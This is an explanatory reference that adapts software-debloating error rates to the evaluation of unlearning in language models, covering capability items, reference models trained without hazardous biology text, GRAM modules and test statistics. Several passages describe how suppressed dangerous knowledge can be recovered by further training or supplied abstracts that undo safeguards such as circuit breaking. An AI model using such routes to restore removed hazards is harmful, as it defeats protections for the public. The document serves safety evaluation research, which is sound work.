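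They then tested the surviving programs with DIFFER, a tool built for the purpose by the security firm Trail of Bits. DIFFER uses differential fuzzing, which generates many variations of a few starting inputs, runs both the original and the debloated program on each one, and compares their outputs. Trail of Bits' *Introducing DIFFER, a new tool for testing and validating transformed programs* (2024) explains that the outputs should match when an input uses a feature that the specification keeps and differ when it uses a feature marked for removal. DIFFER reports any result that breaks these rules, along with crashes. Users can tell it to ignore harmless differences, such as timestamps.

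Each rule uses a program's behaviour as evidence of a debloating error. Wrong output from a kept feature suggests a false removal, and unchanged output from an unwanted feature suggests a false retention. Brown and colleagues ran DIFFER for up to 12 hours on each of 90 programs. (The 90 probably include five that Chisel had returned unchanged; the researchers left these out of the success rate.) They found errors or crashes in 25 programs. Of the other 65, 39 still had features marked for removal, and the remaining 26 passed.

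Those 26 are the source of the 13% success rate for sound and robust programs. Brown and colleagues attribute 20 of them to attempts to remove code that is useless to everyone, mainly library functions that the program can never call. Such code can go without any decision about what users need. The eight tools that remove features some users want produced only six of the successes, or about 4% of their 160 attempts. (The published figure is 6 of 180, which doesn't fit the total of 200.)

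A tool can also keep a function but break the code inside it, and a false removal rate counted by function can miss that damage. Bilal and colleagues report a rate of 0% for Occam on nginx, counted this way. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Occam processed all four of the most complex programs, including nginx, but none of the resulting programs passed the performance test. These results don't contradict each other, because the two teams used different specifications and probably different versions of nginx.

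DIFFER can miss errors too, because, as Trail of Bits acknowledges, it can't try every input to a complex program. It would also probably miss the fault in gzip. Compression was marked for removal, so DIFFER would check that the debloated program behaves differently from the original, and deleting a file without compressing it would meet that test. In a hand-made ground truth, the leftover deletion code would count as an error whether or not anyone ran it.

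### What Deblometer found in Java tools

Klauke and colleagues used Deblometer to test three Java debloaters. ProGuard uses only static analysis. JShrink can also observe running code, but they used its default setting, which doesn't. Deptrim combines static and dynamic analysis. The table below adds up their counts for methods across the test cases, and the rates were calculated for this reference.

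| Tool | Needed methods removed (of 56) | Unneeded methods kept (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| Deptrim | 2 (4%) | 49 (72%) |
| JShrink | 15 (27%) | 10 (15%) |
| ProGuard | 13 (23%) | 8 (12%) |

The static tools mostly kept too much in the C programs, but in the Java programs ProGuard and JShrink kept little that was unneeded and removed about a quarter of the needed methods. Java lets a program look up code by name while it runs, and a static tool that can't work out the name may wrongly conclude that nothing uses the code.

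All three tools failed on dynamic class loading, in which a program chooses a class to load as it runs. Each tool removed everything unneeded, but also removed two of the six needed classes, two of the four needed methods and both needed fields.

Deptrim was the only tool that kept all the needed methods in the reflection tests, and Klauke and colleagues credit its dynamic analysis. But Deptrim had removed nothing from that program, so the original file would have received the same perfect score.

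Deptrim's published precision for methods in the tests of abstract classes is 28% in the text but 48% in the results table. The table's counts show that Deptrim kept all 5 needed methods and 13 of the 20 unneeded ones, so its precision is 5 out of 18, or 28%. The 48% appears to be a mistake.

Klauke and colleagues also ran every output that was missing something it needed: one from Deptrim, five from JShrink and seven from ProGuard. The Deptrim output crashed, as did all five from JShrink and three from ProGuard. The other four ProGuard outputs ran without any error message but behaved differently, so a test that checks only for crashes would pass them. In Java, a class can replace a method it inherits from a more general class. If a debloater removes the replacement, Java calls the inherited method instead, and the program continues with the wrong instructions.

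## Defining the two errors for a model's capabilities

Bilal and colleagues could calculate their two rates because a program has countable units and two people had determined which ones should stay. A language model has neither countable units of capability nor such a record, so applying the rates to its capabilities requires choosing a unit and a source of ground truth. The definitions below are original to this reference, since no published work appears to apply the debloating rates to models.

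*To Forget or Not?* (Tian, Liang and colleagues, 2024) presents KnowUnDo, a benchmark about copyright and privacy. It uses the law to sort questions about the same book or author into those a model should stop answering and those it should still answer. In the paper's example, a model should forget where J.K. Rowling lives but still be able to name her most representative work. The paper reports the percentage of forbidden questions the model got wrong and the percentage of permitted questions it got right. Subtracting these from 100% gives something close to a false retention rate and a false removal rate, respectively. The rates defined here also account for what the original model could do, and they treat the way of asking as part of the unit.

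### A capability item

The unit of measurement is a capability item, which consists of a task, a way of eliciting an answer, and a pass mark. For example, the task might be to explain how a hospital laboratory should store virus samples. The tester asks one plain question, supplies no reference material, and passes the model if an expert finds at least four of five answers free of errors. Changing any part makes a different item.

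The definition should specify the type of question asked, because it can change the result completely. Peleg and colleagues used RMU to remove 25 facts about the 1986 *Challenger* disaster from a small Llama model. On direct questions, such as how many seconds after liftoff the *Challenger* broke apart, the model got 92% of the facts right before the removal and 4% afterwards. When they added indirect questions, which described the disaster without naming it, the figure after removal rose to 80%. On reversed questions, which supply the fact and ask for the event, it was 100%.

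An item also has to state what material the model receives. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on data without text about biological threats. The models lacked much of that knowledge, but they did well on questions about it when the prompt included a research abstract containing the answer. Whether they count as having the capability therefore depends on whether the user has the abstract to give them.

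A pass mark has to allow for guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, where random guessing scores about 25%. Guessing can also produce apparent false removals when the model has lost nothing. Suppose the original model knows the answers to half of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest. It passes about 62.5% of them, and a fifth of those passes are lucky guesses. If unlearning leaves its knowledge intact but changes its guesses, it will fail about three-quarters of the questions it previously guessed correctly, giving an apparent false removal rate of 15%.

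Testers can reduce this effect by asking each question three times with the options shuffled and requiring three right answers. A model that guesses at random would then pass about 1.6% of the questions. Shuffling doesn't stop a model from passing by always picking the longest answer, so the questions need screening too. O'Brien and colleagues dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868.

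### The two rates

Let N be the set of needed items that the original model passes, D the set of dangerous items it passes, and P the set of items the unlearned model passes. The sign ∩ means "in both sets".

False removal rate = 100 × |N − P| / |N|

False retention rate = 100 × |D ∩ P| / |D|

Both rates start from what the original model could do, just as the debloating rates start from the original program. If a model never knew a fact, its failure to give that fact afterwards is neither damage nor success. This restriction matters in practice, because according to *Confess What You Know* (2026), forget sets that people fix in advance often fail to match what a model has memorised. Sometimes an unlearned model passes an item that the original failed. Testers should count those gains separately, so that they don't hide losses elsewhere. (Debloating has a counterpart, since tools that work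 inside the compiler can add specialised copies of functions.)

Most of a model's capabilities are neither needed nor dangerous, and these form a third set. For example, a chemistry assistant does not need to know the plot of a minor novel, but removing that knowledge would make nobody safer. In debloating, such capabilities would count as bloat, and keeping them would be an error. Tian and colleagues took the opposite view for unlearning, defining the ideal model as one that behaves like the original on everything outside their two groups of questions.

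We report the share of these neutral items that the model lost, but do not count the losses as errors. A large loss is still a warning, because any list of needed items is probably incomplete, and a method that damages many neutral items has probably damaged some needed ones that the list omits.

### Capabilities that are half lost

Suppose a model used to solve a debugging task on eight attempts out of ten and now solves it on four. With a pass mark of five, the capability has gone. With a pass mark of three, nothing has happened. A graded version of the rates avoids the cut-off by measuring how much of each capability survives:

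k = (s_new − f) / (s_old − f), limited to between 0 and 1

Here s_old is the original model's score on the item, s_new is the unlearned model's score, and f is the floor, the score a model without the capability would get. The floor is 25% for a four-option question and usually about zero for an open-ended task. In the debugging example, k is 0.5.

Graded false removal = 100 × the average of (1 − k) over needed items

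Graded false retention = 100 × the average of k over dangerous items

If every score is either 0 or 1 and the floor is 0, these formulas give the same results as the simple rates. They work only for items on which the original model scored well above the floor, because otherwise the denominator of k is close to zero.

*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) similarly measures forgetting as progress from the original model's score towards a retrained model's score, capped at 1. Its formula uses absolute differences, so improvement on the forbidden material would also count as progress. The signed differences in k prevent this.

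The graded version can understate danger. If a model gives a hazardous answer on one attempt in ten, k may be only about 0.1, but someone who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of getting the answer at least once, which is enough if they can recognise it. An ordinary user, however, needs help that works most of the time. It therefore makes sense to judge dangerous items by the worst case and needed items by the average, as Peleg and colleagues do. They treat a fact as forgotten only if none of their questions brings it out, but they average the results over the questions the model should still answer.

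### Two sources of ground truth

Calculating the two error rates requires a record of which items the model should still pass after unlearning and which it should fail. People can create this record by labelling each item as needed, dangerous or neither. Evaluators can instead use a reference model trained without the dangerous material, in which case the unlearned model should pass the items the reference model passes and fail the rest. The two methods usually agree, but the reference model can pass an item labelled dangerous or fail one labelled needed.

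A reference model may still be able to do something dangerous, because it can learn or infer the capability from permitted data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, give a harmless example. GPT-2, an early language model, learned from English documents, a few of which quoted bits of French. Users could still get basic French from it. If French were a hazard, people would label it for removal, but a reference model trained without French documents might still pass the simpler test items. A reference model might likewise work out a dangerous answer by combining facts from ordinary textbooks.

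A reference model may also lack a benign skill because only the removed data taught it. Rathi and Radford cite earlier research in which models that had seen less toxic text were worse at recognising it. A company that moderates online comments needs that skill, so people would label it as needed. But a reference model trained without toxic text might fail a test item for it, and using that model as the standard would then mark the skill for removal.

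| Label | Reference model | If the unlearned model passes | If the unlearned model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed | Passes | No error | False removal by both standards |
| Needed | Fails | False retention by the reference standard | False removal by the labels |
| Dangerous | Passes | False retention by the labels | False removal by the reference standard |
| Dangerous | Fails | False retention by both standards | No error |

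In the two middle rows, every possible result is an error by one of the two standards, so researchers have to say which standard they are using.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) trace part of the confusion to two goals. "Untraining" undoes the effect of particular training examples. A model retrained without those examples may still answer them correctly by generalising from similar ones, in which case a well-untrained model should too. "Unlearning", in their narrower sense, removes a whole concept or behaviour, so the right comparison is a model that never saw any example of it.

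Triantafillou and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to find every such example. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) makes the same point about forget sets, which often cover only part of what people want to remove because the training data may contain similar information elsewhere. For very general capabilities, there may be no sensible set of examples to leave out. Triantafillou and colleagues mention detecting edges in images, which a model could learn from almost any picture.

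The labels should define the two rates, because a hazard is just as dangerous when it is easy to infer. The reference model is more useful for explaining the results. If it fails a dangerous item that the unlearned model passes, the method missed something it could have removed. If the reference model also passes the item, undoing the effect of the dangerous data wouldn't be enough, and the developer would have to remove more material or rely on another safeguard.

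### Where the comparison with code breaks down

Capabilities inside a model are not separated the way lines of code are. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) trained small networks on two groups of logic puzzles, then deleted the neurons that mattered least to one group. The networks could often still recover some ability on the other group. When they cut down a Llama model to specialise it in Python code and then retrained it briefly, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least relevant.

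Michaud and colleagues also found that some skills depend on simpler ones. A network learned a composite puzzle in 27 of 40 runs when its training included the simpler puzzles that made it up, and in none of 40 runs when its training included none of them. They warn that the task is contrived, but if real skills depend on each other in this way, a dangerous skill and a needed one could both depend on the same simpler skills.

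Capability items count behaviours, not parts of a model. One change to the weights might cause 50 failures or only one, depending on how many questions the testers wrote about the affected knowledge. Debloating has a milder version of this problem. An important line of code counts the same as a trivial one, but the scorer doesn't decide how many lines there are.

A perfect score may also be impossible for a model. The hand-cut version of mkdir has 0% false removal and 0% false retention by definition, so debloaters know that such a program exists, but nobody can cut a model down by hand to show the same. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, making a model forget something from its original training always makes it lose some other knowledge too. The result doesn't apply to facts added later by fine-tuning, a further round of training on a smaller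 dataset, because restoring the earlier model removes them without any other loss. The proof concerns continuous scores, so the loss could be too small to make the model fail any test item.

Sampling matters more in practice. Bilal and colleagues could check every line of mkdir, but testers can only write questions about a small part of a model's knowledge. The choice of questions made a large difference in Peleg and colleagues' *Challenger* experiment. RMU lowered the model's score on unrelated general knowledge from 86% to 84%, but its score on other facts about the shuttle, such as the year it first flew, fell from 44% to zero.

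By the definition above, the false removal rate was 100% for facts about the shuttle. For general knowledge it was at least 2%, and possibly higher if the model lost some answers and gained others. Suppose a tester combined both kinds of knowledge in one test, using only needed items that the original model passes. If a tenth of the items were shuttle facts and the rest were general knowledge, the combined rate would be about 12%. If half were shuttle facts, it would be about 51% for the same model. A false removal rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester reports where the items came from, and separate rates for closely related and distant knowledge are more useful than one average.

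Debloating a program such as mkdir also starts with a list of what to keep, and everything else can go, whereas unlearning a hazard starts with a list of what to remove, and everything else should stay. Michaud and colleagues' work on Python is closer to debloating because it starts from one skill to keep. In ordinary unlearning, nobody writes down most of what should survive, so evaluators have to build the needed set specially for the test.

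Finally, a capability can be both needed and dangerous, whereas a line of code is either needed or unneeded under a given specification. Lizzo and Heck give the example of Botox, which doctors use to treat migraine. Because the drug is a toxin, a question about that treatment touches on knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *BLUR* (2025) is a benchmark built around such overlaps.

No method can avoid every error when some items are both needed and dangerous. Suppose people label 20 items as both, out of 400 needed items and 100 dangerous ones. Removing all 20 adds 5 percentage points to the false removal rate, and keeping them all adds 20 points to the false retention rate. Existing methods do more damage than this overlap makes unavoidable, according to *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026), which cites several benchmarks where standard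 methods struggled to suppress hazardous answers without harming closely related expertise. In *DUSK* (2025), almost every method that removed the target information also damaged knowledge shared by the forget and retain sets.

Narrower items can resolve some of these conflicts. *ConceptGuard* pairs harmful and benign uses of the same concept, and defines success as preventing the harmful use while preserving the benign one. Treating migraine with Botox is then labeled needed and misusing the toxin is labeled dangerous, so no item has both labels. But if both answers depend on the same facts, a model that gives only the benign answer still contains that knowledge. Its false retention rate would be low because the model suppresses the harmful answer, and an attacker might be able to undo the suppression.

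### A worked example with unequal harms

The numbers in this example are invented. An original model passes 400 needed items and 100 dangerous ones. After unlearning, model A fails 40 of the needed items and still passes 25 of the dangerous ones. Its false removal rate is 10% and its false retention rate is 25%, so it kept 90% of what it should have kept and lost 75% of what it should have lost. The debloating F1 is the harmonic mean of those two figures:

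2 × 90 × 75 / (90 + 75) = 82 (rounded)

Unlearning researchers often use the harmonic mean too. *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a common framework for comparing methods, uses it because a high score then requires doing well on every component, and *Spectral Unlearning* (2026) follows the same framework. The closest match to the debloating score is in *Cascade* (2026), which takes the harmonic mean of one forgetting score and one utility score. *Cascade* wrongly claims that this mean can never exceed the smaller score. It can be 82, for example, when the smaller score is 75. But it never exceeds twice the smaller score, so a model that forgets everything, both useful and dangerous, still scores zero.

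Now suppose another method produces model B, which removes more of everything.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Needed items lost (of 400) | 40 (10%) | 120 (30%) |
| Dangerous items kept (of 100) | 25 (25%) | 10 (10%) |
| Harmonic mean (higher is better) | 82 | 79 |
| Cost if w = 1 (lower is better) | 35 | 40 |
| Cost if w = 5 (lower is better) | 135 | 80 |

The weighted error in the last two rows is the false removal rate plus w times the false retention rate. The weight w is how many points of false removal someone would accept to avoid one point of false retention. Model A has the better harmonic mean and the lower weighted error when w is 1, but model B has the lower weighted error when w is above about 1.3. A developer releasing a model's weights to the public might choose a high w because nobody can recall the model later, while a hospital using a model that only its own staff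 can reach might choose a lower w.

Unlearning research already uses weighted scores. *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) explicitly weights forgetting and retained ability at 0.5 each. Equal weights are still a judgement about harm, and the people who design an evaluation are not necessarily the people who should make that judgement.

Harm also varies within each set. Suppose five of the 100 dangerous items are each 20 times as harmful as any of the other 95. If model A kept 25 of the less harmful items and none of the severe ones, its retained items would account for about 13% of the total harm. If model B's ten items included all five severe ones, they would account for about 54%. Model A would then be far better, even for someone who cares mainly about danger. The two simple rates don't reflect these differences in severity, so testers should at least list the most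 serious items that the model still passes.

### A published score with a different baseline

Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, propose a single score called S-unlearning. It multiplies a measure of forgetting by a measure of retained ability:

S-unlearning = U × R

For dangerous knowledge, R is the model's MMLU accuracy corrected for guessing, (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75, so a model that guesses every answer gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1. U is based on WMDP accuracy with a similar correction. It is presumably 1 minus the corrected accuracy, since a lower WMDP score means better forgetting. Without the correction, a model that knows nothing would have a false retention rate of about 25% on four-option questions.

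However, S-unlearning doesn't measure change from the original model. The four models that Atil and colleagues tested scored between 0.27 and 0.30 before any unlearning, because they already got many WMDP questions wrong. An unmodified model scores zero on the harmonic mean, as does a debloater that removes nothing.

The best possible score also depends on the original model. Before unlearning, a hypothetical model with 58% on WMDP and 65% on MMLU scores about 0.56 × 0.53, or 0.30. If it lost all its hazardous knowledge and nothing else, it would score only about 0.53. A reader who saw a score of 0.30 by itself might therefore think the unlearning had partly worked. RMU scored 0.29 on one of the Llama models, the same as that model had scored before unlearning.

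Two of the unlearned models scored 0.00, including one produced by Atil and colleagues' own method. The formula implies that their MMLU accuracy fell to about the level of guessing. S-unlearning ranks these two models below the untouched ones, whereas the harmonic mean gives both groups zero. Whether a useless model is worse than a dangerous one depends on the weight given to each error, so neither ranking is right for everyone.

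A single score does not show how a method trades forgetting against utility. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) compared six methods on forgetting, utility and resistance to attempts to recover the removed knowledge, and found that none did well on all three. RMU preserved 99.2% of the model's utility but removed little of the target knowledge.

### How much a test can establish

Unlike a count of every line of mkdir, a capability test always has sampling error, because its items stand in for many more that the testers could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends treating test questions as a sample from a larger, unseen population and reporting the resulting uncertainty. In the worked example, model A's false removal rate of 10% has a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 13%. Its false retention rate of 25%, which comes from fewer items, has an interval of about 17%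 to 34%.

Even a perfect result leaves some uncertainty about the false retention rate. If a model's true rate were 3%, the chance of it passing none of 100 independent dangerous items would be 0.97^100, or about 5%, so a result with no passes can't confidently rule out a rate of around 3%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the true rate after such a result is 3 divided by the number of items. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 items without a pass.

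Estimating a low rate accurately takes many more items. *The BOSARIS Toolkit* (2013), written for speaker recognition, recommends having at least 30 errors before trusting an error rate. If the true rate of false retentions is 1%, that would require about 3,000 dangerous items that the original model passes. WMDP has only 3,668 questions, and the original model will fail many of them.

These calculations assume the items are independent. If 100 items are really ten facts with ten wordings each, and the model either knows a fact in every wording or doesn't know it at all, the test has only ten independent results. With no passes, the true rate could then be as high as about 26%. Different wordings are still worth including because they reveal knowledge that a single question would miss, but testers should calculate the uncertainty from the number of facts.

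Adding more items to a test doesn't correct bias in how they were chosen. If the people writing the items never think of a particular hazard, more items will narrow the confidence interval, but the test still won't cover that hazard. Attackers don't choose their questions at random either. A false retention rate of 1% is an average across dangerous items, and an attacker may need only one that the model still passes.

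## Using a model trained without the dangerous material as the standard

A reference model, trained on the same data minus the dangerous material, offers another source of ground truth. It is useful because nobody can read a model's weights the way two annotators could read the code of mkdir to decide which lines a deployment needs. With a reference model, researchers also don't have to list the capabilities to keep.

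### What it means to match a retrained model

The usual definition comes from work on privacy. Triantafillou and colleagues give a version that Neel and colleagues published in 2021. Call the training data D, the forget set S, and the remaining data D − S. A(D − S) is a model retrained on the remaining data, and U is the model that an unlearning method produces from the original. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so two retraining runs give two slightly different models. The definition therefore compares probabilities. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every set R of possible models,

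Pr[A(D − S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U is in R] + δ

Pr[U is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D − S) is in R] + δ

Any property of a model must be about as likely after unlearning as after retraining. ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small extra difference. If both are zero, the two procedures must produce the same distribution of models. If ε is 0.1, δ is 0.01, and 20% of retrained models can answer a certain question, then between about 17% and 23% of unlearned models must be able to answer it.

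The limits apply in both directions, so a method fails the definition if it removes too little or too much. But a developer with one unlearned model and one retrained model can't check the definition directly, because the probabilities describe many runs of each procedure. The definition also compares the models' weights, whereas most testers compare their answers. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) accepts either kind of comparison as long as the standard is a retrained model.

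### Removing examples and removing what they represent

Nothing in this definition requires a model to fail on the forget set. How much a model loses depends on how far it relied on those particular examples, which researchers measure with a memorisation score:

memorisation of x = Pr[correct on x after training with x] − Pr[correct on x after training without x]

Triantafillou and colleagues give the example of a cat photo labelled "chair". A model will give that label only if it trained on that photo, so the score is high. For a correctly labelled cat photo the score is close to zero, because a model learns the same thing from the other cat photos. If a forget set contains only low-scoring examples, and they have little effect on the model's other answers, the right way to undo their influence is to leave the model unchanged.

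Retraining a model without the forget set may not remove a hazard if the forget set contains only some of the dangerous material. Suppose 20 papers in the training data describe the same dangerous method, and the forget set contains five of them. A model retrained without those five could still learn the method from the other 15. Retraining without the five is the standard only for what Triantafillou and colleagues call "untraining". For "unlearning" in their narrower sense, the standard is A(D − S_full), the model trained without S_full, where S_full is every example of the behaviour in the training data (here, all 20 papers).

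Methods designed for untraining can fail at removing the effects of corrupted training data. Triantafillou and colleagues cite experiments by Goel and colleagues (2024) in which such methods failed badly when the forget set contained only some of the corrupted examples.

To apply the stricter standard, someone has to decide what belongs in S_full, because a partial forget set doesn't specify it. Five papers on enhancing influenza viruses could represent influenza enhancement, virus enhancement in general, or all of virology. Each interpretation gives a different S_full and a different reference model. Retraining can show how a model behaves under each interpretation, but it can't determine which one to use.

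Triantafillou and colleagues also point out that researchers usually work with models that somebody else trained, so the forget set may not be in the training data. In that case D − S equals D, and the first definition would require no change to the model, however much knowledge of the hazard it contained.

### The rule, and two objections to it

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for removing the influence of a precisely specified set of training data. They judge the result by the reference standard from the previous section, under which the unlearned model should keep what the reference model has and lose everything else.

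The rule applies to useful capabilities as well as dangerous ones. Yoon and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains a model on worked mathematical reasoning copied from another company's model without permission, and later has to remove it. If the copied data also made the model better at mathematics in general, the developer has to remove that improvement too, unless the retrained model also has it. A model that refuses to answer the copied problems might look successful but still have the improvement. Yoon and colleagues admit that this requirement is often uncomfortable.

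Researchers who use a retrained model as the standard argue that much of what is called unlearning doesn't qualify. They describe WMDP as a measure of capability suppression because it doesn't test whether a model resembles one trained without a defined set of documents. They also criticise studies that judge success only by wrong answers on the forget set. A retrained model may still get some of those questions partly right, so a model that refuses all of them can score better while being less like the retrained one. TOFU, a benchmark for testing whether models forget fictitious material, avoids this problem by comparing each unlearned model with a retrained one, but some later studies used TOFU's questions without the retrained model.

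Yoon and colleagues argue that a goal can be worth defining even when it is hard to reach, in response to the objection that nobody can afford to retrain a frontier model for each removal. If retraining is impossible, they say, researchers should either name the best available substitute or describe their aim as something other than unlearning. Possible substitutes include a smaller retraining study, a rerun of only the later stage of training, or a copy of the model saved before it was trained on the unwanted data.

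This reply addresses the terminology better than the measurement. A copy of the model saved before it was trained on the dangerous material is useful if that material arrived late in training, but dangerous knowledge from web pages and research papers may appear throughout. A smaller reference model may fail a question about dangerous material because of its size rather than because its training data lacked the answer.

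The other objection is that people may not want the retrained model. It might make up an answer when it lacks the facts, or still give the unwanted answer because the same information appears elsewhere in its data. Yoon and colleagues reply that both outcomes are consistent with removing the influence of the chosen data. A developer who wants the model to withhold even facts found in permitted data is setting a policy about behaviour, and should judge the result against that policy.

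That is a good answer for privacy or copyright, where the complaint is about particular data, but the objection largely stands for dangerous capabilities, because people who fear a pathogen don't care which document the model learned about it from.

### Deep Ignorance: reference models for biology

O'Brien and colleagues trained models without text about biological threats, and these could serve as reference models. Each has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The team also trained a model of the same size on unfiltered text for comparison.

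The filter begins with a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, selected from those a language model extracted from 15,231 of the papers in WMDP's biology forget set. It flags any document that contains at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The "strong" filter discards every flagged document. The "weak" filter does the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it passes flagged documents to a small classifier, which restores the ones it classifies as harmless. Even when the team used the classifier in both stages, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

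| Model | Hazard questions, multiple choice | Hazard questions, options hidden | MMLU | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The multiple-choice column uses the 868 screened WMDP questions from the previous section. For the next column, the team showed the model only the question and counted the model as correct if it gave the right answer a higher length-adjusted probability than any of the three wrong ones. Random guessing scores 25% in both columns.

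The filtered models score 9 or 10 points above chance on multiple choice, but at about chance when the options are hidden. When the graded formula from the previous section is applied to these averages, the filtered models keep 50–58% of the unfiltered model's above-chance score on multiple choice and 0–16% with the options hidden.

Using a filtered model as the standard changes what counts as success on WMDP. Researchers usually want an unlearned model to score about 25%, but models trained without the flagged documents scored 34–35%. If unlearning lowered the unfiltered model's score to 25%, it would therefore have removed more than filtering did, which is a false removal by this standard. The filtered models' points above 25% could come from permitted biology texts or from tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues ruled out the possibility that filtered models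 scored lower only because they were unfamiliar with the format. Extra training on about 99,000 multiple-choice questions raised the scores of the unfiltered and weakly filtered models by about two points each, so the gap between them remained.

General ability changed little. The weakly filtered model scored 54% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, compared with 47% for the unfiltered model. But elsewhere the paper reports 52% for the unfiltered model, so much of the improvement may be noise.

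The filter is less precise than an ideal reference would need. On labelled documents based on WMDP's papers, the blocklist caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but about 42% of the documents it flagged were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues also trained a model with a much more selective classifier in both stages, and that filter discarded under 1% of the documents in the main stage instead of 8%. They chose to remove too much rather than too little, which makes sense for a safeguard but is a flaw in a reference model. If the filter deleted a harmless immunology paper, the reference model may lack that paper's content, and an unlearned model that still has it would seem to have a false retention.

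Filtering was much harder to reverse than the other safeguards the team tried. The team trained the models further on 305 million tokens of the kind of biological text that the filter targets. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as existing safeguards added after training. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a finished model to redirect its internal activations when it processes harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazard scores. The filtered models could therefore also serve as a baseline for relearning tests.

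The filtered models could still answer hazardous questions when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. The test used 1,000 abstracts from the WMDP forget set, with a question about each written by another AI model. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking resisted answering, but no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker both trained the model further and supplied the abstract.

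The two sources of ground truth lead to different conclusions about that result. If people label answering from a supplied abstract as dangerous, circuit breaking worked as intended. By the reference standard, it caused a false removal, because a model never trained on the dangerous material can still read an abstract and answer questions about it.

The team released these models and suggests using them to study unlearning. Researchers could apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered model and calculate both error rates by comparing the result with a filtered model. The match would not be exact, because the team replaced the deleted text by repeating some documents and adding others. The models are also weak by current standards. Even Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, released in 2024, scored 65% on the multiple-choice questions, while the unfiltered model scored 43%.

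### GRAM: imitating several filtered models at once

A developer might want one version of a model for virologists and another for security engineers, each without the other's dual-use knowledge. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each version. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) tries to get all the versions from one run with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules).

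GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive topic to every layer of the network. When the model trains on virology text, the virology module learns from every batch, but the rest of the network learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology should then build up mostly in the virology module. During some of the training on general text, GRAM also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the main network works well with or without it. To remove virology knowledge after training, the developer deletes the virology module.

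Roland and colleagues use separately filtered models as the standard, and compare the models mostly by how well they predict text. They convert each model's prediction loss into a compute ratio, which is the share of an unfiltered model's training after which that model predicted the text equally well:

compute ratio = (training steps the unfiltered model needed to reach this loss) / (training steps it needed to reach its own final loss)

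A ratio of 1 means the model predicts the text as well as the fully trained unfiltered model. A ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the unfiltered model did 60% of the way through training. Since loss falls more slowly as training continues, a fairly large difference in the ratio can reflect a small difference in loss.

The most realistic comparison in the GRAM paper used models with 800 million weights. They were trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, with Lisp standing in for specialised code. GRAM came close to the performance of separately filtered models on both the topics it kept and the ones it removed, using a fifth of the training compute.

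Roland and colleagues then compared models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. As the models and their training data grew, the filtered models fell further behind the unfiltered ones on the removed topics but stayed close on everything else. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models improve on any topic mainly by learning how language works, while larger ones gain more from the topic's own text. If so, a retraining study that used small models would underestimate how much a large model learned from dangerous data, which would weaken one of the substitutes that Yoon and colleagues propose.

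The results for the largest models are less certain. Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion and 5 billion weights. At 5 billion weights, GRAM also did unexpectedly well on the topic it kept, which they attribute to a change in their training procedure.

Prediction loss is not a direct count of false removals or false retentions. A slightly higher loss on virology papers can mean that the model has lost one dangerous method or that it predicts every sentence slightly less well. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that loss may be an incomplete measure, and that it may be impossible for any method to separate capabilities that overlap heavily.

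### When the labels are incomplete

A filtered model is only as good a standard as the labels used to filter its training data. To test this, Roland and colleagues hid the topic labels on half of the training data. The filtering method treated the unlabelled text as general text, so the model trained on half of the sensitive material. That model reached a compute ratio of 0.85 on the topics the filter was meant to remove. GRAM, which let every module learn from unlabelled text, reached only 0.60 after its topic modules were deleted.

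Roland and colleagues attribute the difference to an effect called absorption, which Shilov and colleagues (2025) also observed in *Beyond Data Filtering*. Once labelled virology text has made a module specialise in virology, the module also tends to pick up what the model learns from unlabelled virology text. Roland and colleagues haven't tested this explanation directly, and they had to resize the modules to get good results in this experiment.

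A reference model is too lenient a standard when dangerous documents are missing labels, because filtering leaves them in its training data. If the reference model learned a dangerous method from one of these documents, an unlearned model that still knows the method will match it, and the test shows no error. When labels are poor, a GRAM model with its modules deleted may therefore be a better standard than a model trained on filtered data.

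### Which side of the reference a model falls on

A signed difference between an unlearned model and its reference shows whether the method removed too little or too much, which distance alone doesn't. According to Yoon and colleagues, MUSE, a benchmark Shi and colleagues published in 2025, measures privacy leakage by running the same attack on the unlearned model and on a retrained one. The attack tries to tell which texts a model was trained on, for instance by checking how confidently the model predicts them. The AUC measures the attack's success as the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

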